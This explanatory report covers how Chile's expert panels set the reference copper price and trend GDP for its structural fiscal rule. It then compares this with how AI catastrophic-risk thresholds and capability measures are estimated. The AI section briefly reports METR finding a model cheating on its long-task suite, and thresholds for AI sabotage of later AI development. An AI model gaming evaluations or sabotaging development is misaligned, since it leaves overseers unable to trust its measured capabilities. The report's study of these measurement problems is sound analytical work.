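| 24 August | Deadline for forecasts and written arguments |
| 4 September | Officials publish the results |
| 30 September | Deadline for the government to send the budget bill to Congress, which has up to 60 days to debate it |

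The Budget Office invited 25 people to the copper panel, and 24 sent forecasts. Each member forecast the average annual price on the London Metal Exchange for every year from 2027 to 2036, in US cents of 2027. To remove inflation, all of them used the same IMF forecast of US consumer prices. Budget Office staff then took these steps:

1. They averaged each member's ten annual prices, which gave 24 figures between 414.7 and 631.0 cents a pound.
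2. They dropped those two extremes.
3. They averaged the remaining 22 figures, which gave 537.3 cents.
4. They rounded the result to 537 cents, or US$5.37 a pound.

The average of all 24 figures is about 536 cents, so dropping the extremes made little difference. The median, which the 2022 text used, would have been about 532. Because each remaining forecast has a weight of one in 22, a member who raises a forecast by 22 cents moves the result by one cent. This protects the price against one careless or biased member, but not against a whole panel that is too optimistic.

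The Budget Office published the members' names in alphabetical order and their forecasts from lowest to highest, so readers cannot match names to forecasts. It also published the reasoning behind each forecast. Anonymity makes it easier for a bank's economist to depart from the bank's official view, but prevents outsiders from checking any one member's record.

In their published arguments, members interpreted the same question in very different ways. The member with the lowest forecast regressed the price on stocks, production, consumption and the exchange rate. Another assumed that the price would fall back towards its average since 1960, about 370 cents, and warned that disappointing returns on investment in AI could reduce demand for copper. A third averaged the long-term prices that mining companies had used in their 2026 project studies, and a fourth estimated a model on futures prices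 going back to 1959. For 2036 alone, the forecasts ran from 359 to 644 cents. The average of 537 cents therefore does not reflect how much the members disagreed about what a normal price is.

All 25 members of the GDP panel sent their forecasts on time, according to La Tercera's *Presupuesto 2027*. El Mostrador's *Presupuesto 2027* (2026) reports that the resulting trend growth is 2.6% for 2027, the same as for 2026, and averages 2.3% for 2027–2031, up from 2.1% for 2026–2030. The output gap can change even when trend growth does not, because the rule compares the levels of trend and actual GDP. If actual GDP grows by less than 2.6%, the ratio of trend to actual GDP rises, and structural revenue rises relative to actual revenue.

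### How much the new copper price is worth

The reference copper price changed far more. It rose from US$4.38 a pound in the 2026 budget to US$5.37, an increase of 99 cents, or 22.6% by CNN Chile's calculation. The increase reclassifies part of the copper revenue from temporary to permanent, so the government may spend it, but it brings in no extra money. If copper sells for US$6.00 a pound, US$1.62 of that counts as temporary under the old reference price and only 63 cents under the new one.

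This 99-cent change is worth about US$3.4 billion a year if each cent is worth US$34 million, a historical figure attributed to the Budget Office. Alonso (2026), in *Cobre, “el salvavidas” de Jorge Quiroz*, cites experts who estimate the additional structural revenue at about US$2 billion, or roughly US$20 million a cent.

| Calculation | Increase in the reference price (cents) | Value of one cent (US$ million) | Extra structural revenue (US$ billion) |
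|---|---|---|---|
| Published prices, historical value per cent | 99 | 34 | 3.4 |
| Both prices in 2027 money, historical value per cent | about 88 | 34 | 3.0 |
| Experts cited by Alonso | 99 | about 20 (implied) | about 2.0 |

Part of the difference comes from inflation, because the old price is in 2026 dollars and the new one is in 2027 dollars. If US prices rise by 2.5% between the two years, the old price of US$4.38 is about US$4.49 in 2027 dollars, and the real increase is about 88 cents. This adjustment lowers the higher estimate by about US$0.4 billion.

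The change of method probably explains much of the rest. A historical value for each cent on the reference price fits the old formula, which multiplied the price gap by the amount of copper sold. A million tonnes is about 2.2 billion pounds, so each cent added about US$22 million to structural revenue for every million tonnes that Codelco sold, however much of that money reached the government. The new method starts from the revenue the government receives and adjusts it in proportion to the reference price. Suppose Codelco sells a million tonnes at US$6.00 a pound, for about US$13 billion, and transfers US$6 billion of it to the government. Each cent on the reference price then adds only US$10 million. Raising the reference price by 99 cents would add US$2.2 billion under the old method and about US$1.0 billion under the new one.

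This example shows only the direction of the change. Its size depends on Codelco's transfers and the private mines' taxes in 2027. Output and taxes have also changed over time, so any fixed value per cent goes out of date. *Ajuste cíclico de los ingresos por cobre bruto*, a Budget Office study (González Rodríguez and Valdivieso Sastre, 2026), examined unresolved problems in the copper adjustment before the ministry replaced it. The US$2 billion estimate is the better guide to the 2027 budget because the experts made it for this round, after the new method came into force.

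The government did not have to spend the extra money. According to La Tercera, the finance minister planned to raise spending by 0% to 1% and begin reducing the structural deficit. Macarena García, an economist at the think tank LyD, agreed that the new figures created considerable room to spend, but recommended putting much of the extra revenue into the country's stabilisation fund. Matías Acevedo, a former budget director, called the copper price optimistic and warned against increasing spending because of it. He found the trend growth figure easier to understand, because a recently approved reform could be changing the economy's structure.

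The timing of the forecasts supports Acevedo's caution. Copper reached a record price on 17 August, a week before they were due. It then fell by 18.1%, to below the price that the government had projected for 2027, according to CNN Chile's *Cobre suma diez caídas consecutivas*. Several members expected prices to fall steadily from 2027, so the record does not prove that the market influenced the panel. But the reference price is fixed at US$5.37 for the whole 2027 budget. If copper sells for less than that, the formula will treat the shortfall as temporary, and the government may borrow to cover it.

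## Has Chile's rule worked better for having the panels?

The panels probably kept ministers from inflating the estimates, especially during the copper boom of the 2000s. Even so, official estimates of trend GDP were too high for most of the next two decades. The finance ministry also still chose the formulas, set the target and decided whether to meet it.

### The case for the panels

The best-known argument for the panels comes from the economist Jeffrey Frankel. His *A Solution to Fiscal Procyclicality* (2011) compared governments' own forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries. On average, governments overestimated their budget balance by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. They overestimated growth by 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8 percentage points over the same horizons. The bias was larger in booms, and larger still among European governments bound by the Stability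 and Growth Pact. Those governments could meet a deficit limit on paper by forecasting more growth.

Chile's official forecasts did not share this bias. Frankel credited the panels rather than the rule, because the European governments also had a rule and their forecasts were worse.

The rule's main success came during the copper boom. For the 2006 budget, the reference copper price was 99 US cents a pound, and copper then sold for about 305. Each cent of the price was worth US$33.5 million that year, according to González Rodríguez and Valdivieso Sastre of the Budget Office. About US$6.9 billion of Codelco's sales therefore counted as temporary under the formula and stayed out of the spending limit.

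Fuentes, Schmidt-Hebbel and Soto (2020) conclude in *Fiscal Rule and Public Investment in Chile* that the rule worked flawlessly in the boom and protected the budget from demands for more spending. Since 2001, revenue growth has varied almost four times as much as spending growth. Spending also stopped rising and falling with GDP. The correlation between their cyclical parts, measured over ten-year periods, fell from above +0.5 before 2001 to about −0.5 after 2007.

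Part of the evidence Frankel published in 2011, before Chile's growth slowed, has not held up. Fuentes and his co-authors found that official forecasts of actual growth were 0.8 percentage points too high on average over 2001–2019. The ministry made those forecasts, since the panel's task was trend GDP, so whether they were biased is only indirect evidence of how well the panels worked.

### How much of the saving did the panels cause?

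Chile was saving before it had a rule. It created a copper stabilisation fund in 1985 as a condition of a World Bank loan. The government ran an average surplus of 1.2% of GDP in 1990–2000, and public debt fell from 37% of GDP in 1992 to 13% in 2000. The average surplus under the rule, in 2001–2019, was 0.3% of GDP. Chile adopted the rule when its finances were strong and its politics stable, so its record in the boom cannot show what the same rule would do for a weaker government.

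The target also explains a large part of the rule's results. Until 2007 the government aimed for a structural surplus of 1% of GDP. With the same panels but a target deficit of 1%, it could have spent an extra 2% of GDP every year and still complied.

When the panel met to set the long-run price for 2006, copper had averaged about 92 cents over the previous ten full years, or roughly 110 cents after adjusting for inflation. The panel's 99 cents was between the two. An average of past prices would have produced similar savings, so the gain came mostly from using a long-run price rather than from having a panel estimate it.

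The panel later chose prices both above and below the historical average. For 2012 it chose 302 cents, when the inflation-adjusted average was about 230. Each cent was worth US$35.4 million, so the difference raised structural revenue by about US$2.6 billion. For 2016 it chose 257 cents, when the average was about 340 and the market price fell to about 220. These choices therefore allowed more spending than the average would have near the end of the boom, and less after it.

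The panel's 2006 price forecast was far too low. Copper averaged about 290 cents over the following ten years in 2006 dollars, nearly three times what the panel expected. The government saved so much partly because the experts did not foresee the boom. The mistake was prudent, but a panel that had correctly predicted a decade of high prices would have let the government spend most of the money.

These comparisons don't show what ministers would have chosen if they had made the estimates themselves. The best evidence is what ministers did in 2009 and 2015 with the parts of the calculation they controlled.

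### The panels' track record

The table compares actual GDP with the official trend in selected years. It also gives the reference price of copper and the average price on the London Metal Exchange, rounded to the nearest five cents for years before 2025.

| Year | Actual GDP compared with official trend GDP | Reference copper price (US cents a pound) | Average London price (US cents a pound) |
|---|---|---|---|
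| 2004 | −5.4% | 88 | 130 |
| 2006 | −1.9% | 99 | 305 |
| 2008 | −1.5% | 137 | 315 |
| 2009 | −8.2% | 199 | 235 |
| 2011 | 0.0% | 259 | 400 |
| 2012 | +0.1% | 302 | 360 |
| 2014 | −3.4% | 304 | 310 |
| 2016 | −2.3% | 257 | 220 |
| 2018 | −1.4% | 277 | 295 |
| 2020 | −12.7% | 286 | 280 |
| 2024 | −0.1% | 386 | 415 |
| 2025 | +0.6% | 409 | 451 |

The GDP comparisons up to 2020 come from *Propuesta de cambios metodológicos y procedimentales para el cálculo del Balance Estructural* (2021), a report by the fiscal watchdog, the Consejo Fiscal Autónomo. The 2024 and 2025 comparisons cover only non-mining GDP and come from *Indicador del Balance Cíclicamente Ajustado* (2026), the annual account of the calculation by the Budget Office (Dipres).

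From 2002 to 2020, the official figures showed output below trend in 17 of 19 years and roughly at trend in the other two. An economy cannot be below trend almost all the time, so the estimates of trend were too high.

Fuentes and colleagues found the same problem in the growth rates. Projections of trend growth for 2003–2006 were close to the estimates economists made in 2019, but from 2007 on they were always higher. The average excess for 2003–2019 was 0.7 percentage points a year. Governments preparing their budgets expected output to be 2.15% below trend on average, while the later estimates put it only 0.05% below. The later average is partly built in, because most methods make the gap average roughly zero over a long period. The budget projections are still hard to defend, because they never put output above trend in 19 years.

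Both the panel and the ministry's method contributed to the error. According to the Consejo Fiscal Autónomo, panel members repeatedly overestimated productivity growth but did not systematically overestimate investment or the labour force. The ministry then smoothed the series with the Hodrick-Prescott filter, which is least reliable for the most recent years.

To separate the two, the council applied a multivariate filter to the historical data as they stood at the time. The median gap was −0.5% of GDP, compared with −2.5% under the official method and −2.9% with the Hodrick-Prescott filter and the growth implied by the panel's forecasts. The ministry has since adopted a multivariate filter, and the gaps for 2024 and 2025 were close to zero, but two years are too few to establish that the bias has gone.

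The council also reports an estimate by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that the bias added 8% of GDP to public debt between 2008 and 2017. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. In 2025 a one-point gap changed structural revenue by about a quarter of a point of GDP. At that rate, the official gaps for 2008–2017, which add up to about −28 points, would have allowed extra spending of about 7% of GDP over the decade, before interest. The IMF figure is reasonable only if output was, on average, at its normal level over those ten years. If part of the slack was real, the bias added less to debt.

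Chile's outside experts did no better than officials in Brussels at estimating the output gap. Research cited by the council found that estimates for the euro area in 2003–2016 understated the gap by about 1.3 points on average, which made structural balances look about 0.5% of GDP better each year. In Chile, the gaps assumed in planning differed from later estimates by about 2.1 points, but the effect on the budget was still about 0.5% of GDP because Chile's budget is less sensitive to output. The comparison is loose, since the methods and years differ and Chile's growth slowed in a way that few economists expected.

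### Does the reference price follow the market?

The reference price rose every year from 88 cents in 2004 to 306 in 2013, although the market peaked in 2011, and did not fall sharply until the 2016 budget. The Consejo Fiscal Autónomo calculated a correlation of only 0.11 between the reference price and the market price for 2006–2020, but a correlation between prices in the same year misses a delayed response.

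The panel made its largest early increase in the reference price at a bad time, in mid-2008, when copper was still expensive. It raised the price for 2009 from 137 to 199 cents. Each cent was worth US$35.1 million, so the increase added about US$2.2 billion to structural revenue for 2009, the year of the global recession.

The first few of a member's ten annual forecasts tend to stay close to the current price, so the council tested whether the rule should ignore them. It compared each version of the reference price with the average market price four to six years later. The existing method had a typical error of 126 cents. A version that used only the forecasts for years six to ten had a slightly negative correlation with the current market price, as intended, but its typical error was 147 cents and it varied more from year to year.

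The council recommended keeping the existing method. Its test covered only 15 panels and one long boom, and the typical error of 126 cents was larger than some of the reference prices.

The errors in the copper and GDP estimates partly offset each other during the boom, because the estimated copper price was too low and estimated trend GDP was too high. Fuentes and his co-authors do not credit the rule for this, and they fault the authorities for leaving the forecasting methods unchanged while the errors persisted.

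### The 2009 breach

When the global recession reached Chile in 2009 and copper revenue fell, Finance Minister Andrés Velasco raised spending and lowered the structural balance target from a surplus of 0.5% of GDP. He also changed the definition of the structural balance, extending the cyclical adjustment to other kinds of revenue and counting temporary tax cuts as cyclical, so that the cuts no longer lowered the measured balance.

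The government appointed a committee in May 2010 under Vittorio Corbo, a former head of the central bank, to repair the rule. Public Issues' *Corbo Commission's Report* (2011), a bulletin from the Chilean think tank LyD, reproduces the committee's recalculation:

| Year | Structural balance by the method used at the time (% of GDP) | Structural balance by the committee's method (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
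| 2006 | +1.0 | +1.1 |
| 2007 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| 2008 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| 2009 | −1.2 | −2.9 |
| 2010 | −2.1 | −2.0 |

The two methods differ by 0.2 points or less in every year except 2009, when they differ by 1.7 points. Changes to the definitions therefore hid more than half of the structural deficit that year, and the panels' estimates played no part in this. The table also shows that Chile missed its targets before most of the crisis spending. The balance was at least half a point below the 1% target in 2007 and about one point below the 0.5% target in 2008.

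Spending more in a deep recession may have been the right policy. The rule had no escape clause, which would have suspended the limit in an emergency and stated how the government must return to it. Velasco could therefore either break the rule openly or change what it measured, and he did some of both. The damage came afterwards, because nothing required the government to restore the old target. From 2011 to 2019, target deficits ranged from 1.0% to 1.8% of GDP, and gross public debt rose from 12.7% of GDP in 2013 to 25.6% in 2018.

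The Corbo committee proposed several repairs:

- The government should go back to adjusting only for GDP and the copper price, and call the result a cyclically adjusted balance.
- Only the executive could invoke an escape clause. A fiscal council would report to Congress on whether it was justified, and the government would have three years to return to the target.
- The target could vary with the output gap, which would leave room for about 0.5% of GDP in extra spending during a slump.
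- When the reference price changed sharply, the government should adjust spending in stages.
- A permanent, independent council should check the calculation.

Finance Minister Felipe Larraín restored the narrower definition for the 2011 budget. Chile did not create the independent council until 2019. LyD's economists objected to the more flexible target, arguing that governments tend to treat good news as permanent and bad news as temporary, so a rule that allows extra spending in slumps will lead to too much spending overall. Chile's later deficits are consistent with that warning, although the government had not adopted the flexible target.

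### When the panel lowered its price

The method changed again in September 2015. For the 2016 budget, the panel had cut the reference price from 307 to 257 cents. Each cent was worth US$38.4 million, so the cut removed about US$1.9 billion of structural revenue. A government with a fixed target would have had to reduce spending by the same amount.

On 28 September the ministry started to calculate the structural balance with "comparable parameters", which held the trend estimates constant when officials compared one year with the next. It argued that changes in the panels' estimates made consecutive balances impossible to compare and obscured what the government had done. That is a fair point, since the reference copper price can change without any change in policy. But under the new method, a lower reference price no longer necessarily reduced spending.

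The ministry returned to the old method in July 2018. By then a single year could have three different structural balances, and the government could commit only to a yearly improvement, not to a level. The advisory fiscal council of the time approved both changes.

### The missed targets and the copper formula

The government missed its structural targets in 2023, 2024 and 2025, by growing margins. The 2023 miss was about half a point of GDP. For 2025 the target was a deficit of 1.6% of GDP, and in February 2026 the Budget Office put the result at 3.55%.

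The actual deficit was only 2.8%. The structural deficit is normally larger than the actual one when copper is expensive, because part of the revenue is temporary. But the Dipres press release *Para perfeccionar la regla fiscal* (2026) attributed 60% of the difference to the adjustment for Codelco, and a Dipres study published with it argued that the adjustment was faulty.

Codelco, the state copper company, sold copper worth about 12.4 trillion pesos in 2025 and transferred 1.75 trillion to the government. The formula put the temporary gain on all the copper sold at 1.51 trillion pesos, and officials subtracted that whole amount from the transfer. This left 0.25 trillion pesos, or 0.07% of GDP, as permanent revenue from Codelco.

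The transfer was small for reasons unrelated to the copper price. Codelco paid no income tax that year because accelerated depreciation on its investment projects had postponed the tax. It paid its first dividend since 2022, after a loss in 2023 and an agreement to reinvest part of its profits. About three-quarters of the transfer came from a 10% levy on its export revenue.

In 2021 the same formula had removed much more, 3.99 trillion pesos or 1.67% of GDP, without an absurd result, because Codelco transferred 4.40 trillion pesos, enough to absorb the adjustment. Codelco paid large dividends and had just started paying income tax again after several years of losses carried forward. The Corbo committee had warned in 2011 that an adjustment based only on prices was incomplete, because what matters is the copper income the government receives.

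Officials also had to choose which price to use. Codelco's reported price for 2025 included provisional invoices to be settled later at market prices, and it averaged 26 cents more than the price without them. The Budget Office used the lower price, which followed the market more closely that year. The choice was defensible, and it made the government's result look 0.2 points of GDP better. With the reported price, the adjustment would have been 0.21% of GDP larger, and Codelco's permanent contribution would have been negative.

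The faulty formula explains only part of the missed target. The actual deficit of 2.8% was well above 1.6%. Because copper sold above its reference price that year and non-mining GDP was 0.6% above trend, any sensible adjustment would have made the structural deficit larger than 2.8%. An error in trend GDP does not explain the miss, because the estimated gap was so small.

### From 3.55% to 3.7% to 3.1%

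A new government took office in March 2026. The fiscal watchdog criticised the copper adjustment in an April report, and in May the ministry said it would adopt a correction. Also in May, the Budget Office published its final calculation for 2025, still using the old method. The actual deficit remained at 2.8%, but the structural deficit rose to 3.7%.

Part of the increase came from a revision to the tonnage of copper sold. Codelco's final data showed sales about 1.6% lower in tonnes than the February figures. The value of the sales hardly changed, so the calculated price per pound rose, and with it the gap from the reference price. For the fourth quarter, the price went from 537.6 to 545 cents. The Codelco adjustment grew from 1.51 to 1.68 trillion pesos, an increase of about 0.05% of GDP. The other adjustments grew by slightly more, most likely because the central bank had updated its GDP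 data, as Dipres also reports.

Later reports give the 2025 structural deficit as 3.1%. The new copper formula, which the ministry adopted in July and which adjusts only the revenue that the government receives, accounts for nearly all of the difference. With the May data, the results are roughly as follows:

| Part of the 2025 calculation | Old formula (% of GDP) | New formula (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
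| Actual deficit | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Temporary revenue from Codelco | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Temporary revenue from large private mines | 0.21 | about 0.14 |
| Temporary revenue from other taxes and health contributions | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Structural deficit | 3.7 | about 3.2 |

The calculation for the private mines is approximate because it applies the average 2025 price to taxes that partly depend on 2024 income, but it comes within about 0.1 points of the later official figure. The revision from 3.7% to 3.1% therefore came from a change in the formula, not from an improvement in the government's 2025 finances.

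The correction has a sound basis, since a company cannot transfer temporary income that it has kept, but it also helped the government that adopted it. In June the two methods differed by 0.9 points for 2026. By October the official projection for that year was a structural deficit of 2.3%, below the target of 2.6%. If the difference had stayed the same, the old method would have shown a deficit of about 3.2%, missing the target again. The Budget Office had already identified the fault under the previous government, so the new government is less likely to have invented it.

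The watchdog was still warning about public debt in October. Debt grows with the actual deficit, whichever formula officials use for the structural one.

### Which errors outside experts reduce

The panels make it harder for a minister to choose a convenient number. In 2009, 2015 and 2025, the ministry or the Budget Office made choices about the definitions, the comparison between years and the copper price in the formula, but it did not replace a panel's estimate with its own. The panels therefore give Chile some protection against political optimism, but only for the two quantities they estimate. The ministry itself forecasts the exchange rate, imports and mining output, and its revenue elasticities went unchanged for years.

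Averaging also reduces the effect of one member's mistake, so the Consejo Fiscal Autónomo recommended panels of 20 to 30 people, including foreign experts. The argument depends on the members' errors being independent. Suppose all members share an error of one point, and each also makes an independent error that is typically one point. A single forecast is then typically wrong by about 1.4 points, and the average of 20 by about 1.02. Adding members cannot reduce the typical error below one point. The panel's long overestimate of productivity growth was a shared error, and economists who read the same data will often make the same mistakes in future.

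A panel also has no influence over the target or compliance. Chilean governments have moved the target from a surplus of 1% of GDP to a deficit of 2.6%, and the rule neither penalizes a miss nor automatically corrects for it the following year. Fuentes and his co-authors recommend an escape clause and a separate limit on public debt. A debt limit would not depend on trend GDP or a normal copper price, and every missed target would count against it, whatever the cause.

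## How are limits on catastrophic AI risk estimated, and how stable are the estimates?

A limit on the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe has the same weakness as a limit on the structural deficit, because nobody can observe the quantity it restricts. AI developers and lawmakers have mostly set limits on things that are easier to measure, such as what a model can do. These limits still depend on estimates, and some estimates published in 2026 varied greatly with the method used.

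### Probabilities, capabilities and ratings

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of a defined harm over a given period. Other industries have used such limits for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers the risk of death for a member of the public unacceptable if it is above one in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite both examples and note that AI companies did not appear to have comparable limits.

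A capability threshold is a limit stated as something an AI system can do, used as a stand-in for risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary framework of the company that develops the Claude models, contains four in the version that took effect on 8 July. They apply to AI systems that could:

- significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical or biological weapons of existing kinds
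- replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this type
- carry out sabotage in sensitive settings, such as the development of later AI systems, that makes a global catastrophe substantially more likely
- automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself.

None of the four states a probability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also use capability thresholds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, notes that such company frameworks set thresholds for capabilities, which are only the source of the risk.

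An overall risk rating is a developer's own judgement of how much risk remains after its safeguards. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic assessed the risk that the company's models would act on goals nobody intended and so contribute to a later catastrophe. They rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required regular Risk Reports that assess overall risk. In August 2026, the company raised its rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell from the change of wording whether the estimated risk doubled or rose tenfold.

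Laws mostly use other measures. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, which must exceed either 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and attaches no numerical probability. The EU's AI Act singles out models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Koessler and colleagues recommend using computing power only as an initial filter, because it is a less direct measure of risk than capability.

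| Kind of limit | What it states | Current use | What analysts must estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | The highest acceptable probability of a defined harm | Aviation and nuclear power; AI researchers have proposed it | Every step from the model to the harm |
| Capability threshold | Something a model can do | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Whether the model can do it, and sometimes what would happen without the model |
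| Overall risk rating | A verdict such as "low" | Anthropic's Risk Reports | The likelihood of harm after safeguards |

### The 2024 proposal and what followed

Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposed using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A regulator or company would first set a limit on risk, such as the maximum number of percentage points by which a new system may raise the likelihood of a cyberattack of a certain size. Analysts would then build a risk model of the pathways from a capability to the harm and use it to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. The company would base its decisions mainly on tests for that capability.

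Koessler and colleagues argued that a risk threshold directly concerns harm to society and lets different dangers be measured in the same unit. A company that sets the threshold in advance is also less free to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. But they considered risk estimates highly unreliable, and warned that a limit on estimated risk gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. European governments under the deficit limits had a similar incentive to forecast higher growth. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, and that their role grow if the estimates improve.

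Two years later, company frameworks still rest on capabilities. Anthropic has also loosened the link between its thresholds and its own conduct. The first version of its policy required safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level and committed the company to pause if they were not ready in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Those recommendations ask a developer to make "a strong argument" that its systems are safe. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model has crossed a threshold.

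Researchers have made more progress with the risk models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper based on a workshop, outlines two approaches. The first sets risk thresholds using a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which the probability of each depends on those that feed into it. The second, SaferAI's method, estimates risk one scenario at a time.

### How a risk model produces a number

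In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI applied its method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by well-resourced states. Each model uses the same basic equation:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

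To get the probability of success, Murray and colleagues split the attack into the steps it needs, such as gaining access to a network and then moving through it. They took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and multiplied the probabilities:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step n, given step n − 1)

SaferAI first estimated every quantity for attackers who make little or no use of AI, drawing on threat reports, past cases and expert review. It then asked experts how each quantity would change if the attackers had an AI system able to solve a particular task from one of two cybersecurity benchmarks. It approached 43 experts, and nine took part. For each quantity, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They discussed their answers in an online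 workshop and then estimated again. The model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert.

A simulation combined the answers. It picked an expert at random, drew a value for each quantity from that expert's range and multiplied the values, then repeated this many times. The results form a distribution of possible damage, from which analysts can read the average and the spread.

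Multiplying estimated probabilities can enlarge their errors. If an attack has five steps and experts give each a 50% chance of success, the estimated chance that the whole attack succeeds is 3.1%. If the true chance is 60% at every step, the attack succeeds 7.8% of the time, two and a half times as often. If the experts' errors are equally large but independent, some estimates are too high and others too low, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5. In the fiscal formula, by contrast, a semi-elasticity of 0.5 halves the effect of an output gap error on the structural balance.

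The same people estimate every step from the same benchmark scores, so an error is likely to affect all the steps. Chile's panel members made a similar shared error when they overestimated productivity growth for years. SaferAI's simulation partly allows for such errors by drawing all the values in a run from the same expert, so runs that use a consistently pessimistic expert produce high damage estimates.

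The results also depended on who made the estimates. Collecting estimates from people takes weeks or months, so the human experts covered only the ransomware model. For all nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a large language model with prompts describing five cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware model, its probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the language model's, in some cases more than ten times as large.

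In two of the nine scenarios, attackers with current AI appeared to cause less damage than attackers without it. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's estimates, which often had narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline and so left out the very high values that raise an average. The average of the human estimates, by contrast, lay above the range that held the middle half of the results, so a few extreme values determined much of it. A limit on expected damage would depend heavily on those values.

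Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers at this stage. They published the numbers so that experts can find the specific step they disagree on, which is harder with a rating such as "low".

### Time horizons and the end of the task suite

Capability thresholds avoid most of this chain because researchers can test a model directly, but the test results can also change. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Any limit on capability needs some measurement, though the time horizon is not itself a limit.

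METR gives a model about 230 tasks, usually several times each, and fits a curve to the share of successes:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Correcting the mistake cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

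The same analysis tested other choices on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest time horizon at the time.

| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| All tasks, corrected method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| The same, with every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 hours |
| All tasks, adjusted for errors in the estimated human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
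| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Only private tasks, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

If a company had set a limit of eight hours, a normal working day, the model would have exceeded it in the first two calculations but not in the other three. The second result is especially awkward because better performance on short tasks lowers the time horizon. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve and move its 50% point towards longer tasks, so removing those failures moves it back towards shorter ones.

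METR found that most reasonable changes to the method lower the estimates for recent models, though the results generally stay within its margins of error, which are often a factor of two in either direction. The margins are wide for a reason that resembles the end-point problem in estimates of potential output. The newest and strongest model is close to the end of the task suite, which has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so few observations show where its success rate falls to 50%. The times humans need for the tasks are also uncertain. In January 2026, METR reported that it had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

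In June, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts in which the model cheated as failures, as it usually does, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, which is far outside the range in which the test suite is reliable. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. A month later, eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reported the same range.

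More data alone would not settle this case, because the dispute is over what counts as doing the task. Finding a loophole does not show whether a model can do the work. Chile's structural deficit for 2025 changed for a similar reason, when the finance ministry redefined temporary copper revenue.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Anthropic's threshold for existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons depends on how much a model helps people who have basic training. Leading models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, which suggests that they could help a great deal. But these benchmarks do not measure manual skill or whether a novice can get the right advice from a model and apply it.

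In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the largest public randomised trial of its kind, Hong and colleagues compared how novices performed in a physical laboratory with and without help from large language models. Independent judges assessed the results, and the researchers registered their statistical plan before they learned which participants had used the models.

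One estimate is that novices with a model were 1.4 times as likely to succeed as novices without one, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, had no effect, or multiplied it by more than two and a half. If a risk model used this estimate for one step, its final probability could vary by a factor of 3.5 across the interval, before accounting for uncertainty in the other steps.

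The trial is still better evidence for that step than a benchmark score, because it measured what people did in a laboratory. Its estimate applies to models from mid-2025. Newer models may help more, and estimating their effect requires a new trial or an assumption about how the effect grows with capability.

### Twice as fast as what?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires an estimate much like that of potential output. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that probably comes from automating AI research. Anthropic defines the acceleration as a doubling of the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. It compares the observed or expected rate with both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the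 fastest sustained rate it has seen without them. Automation must also plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling.

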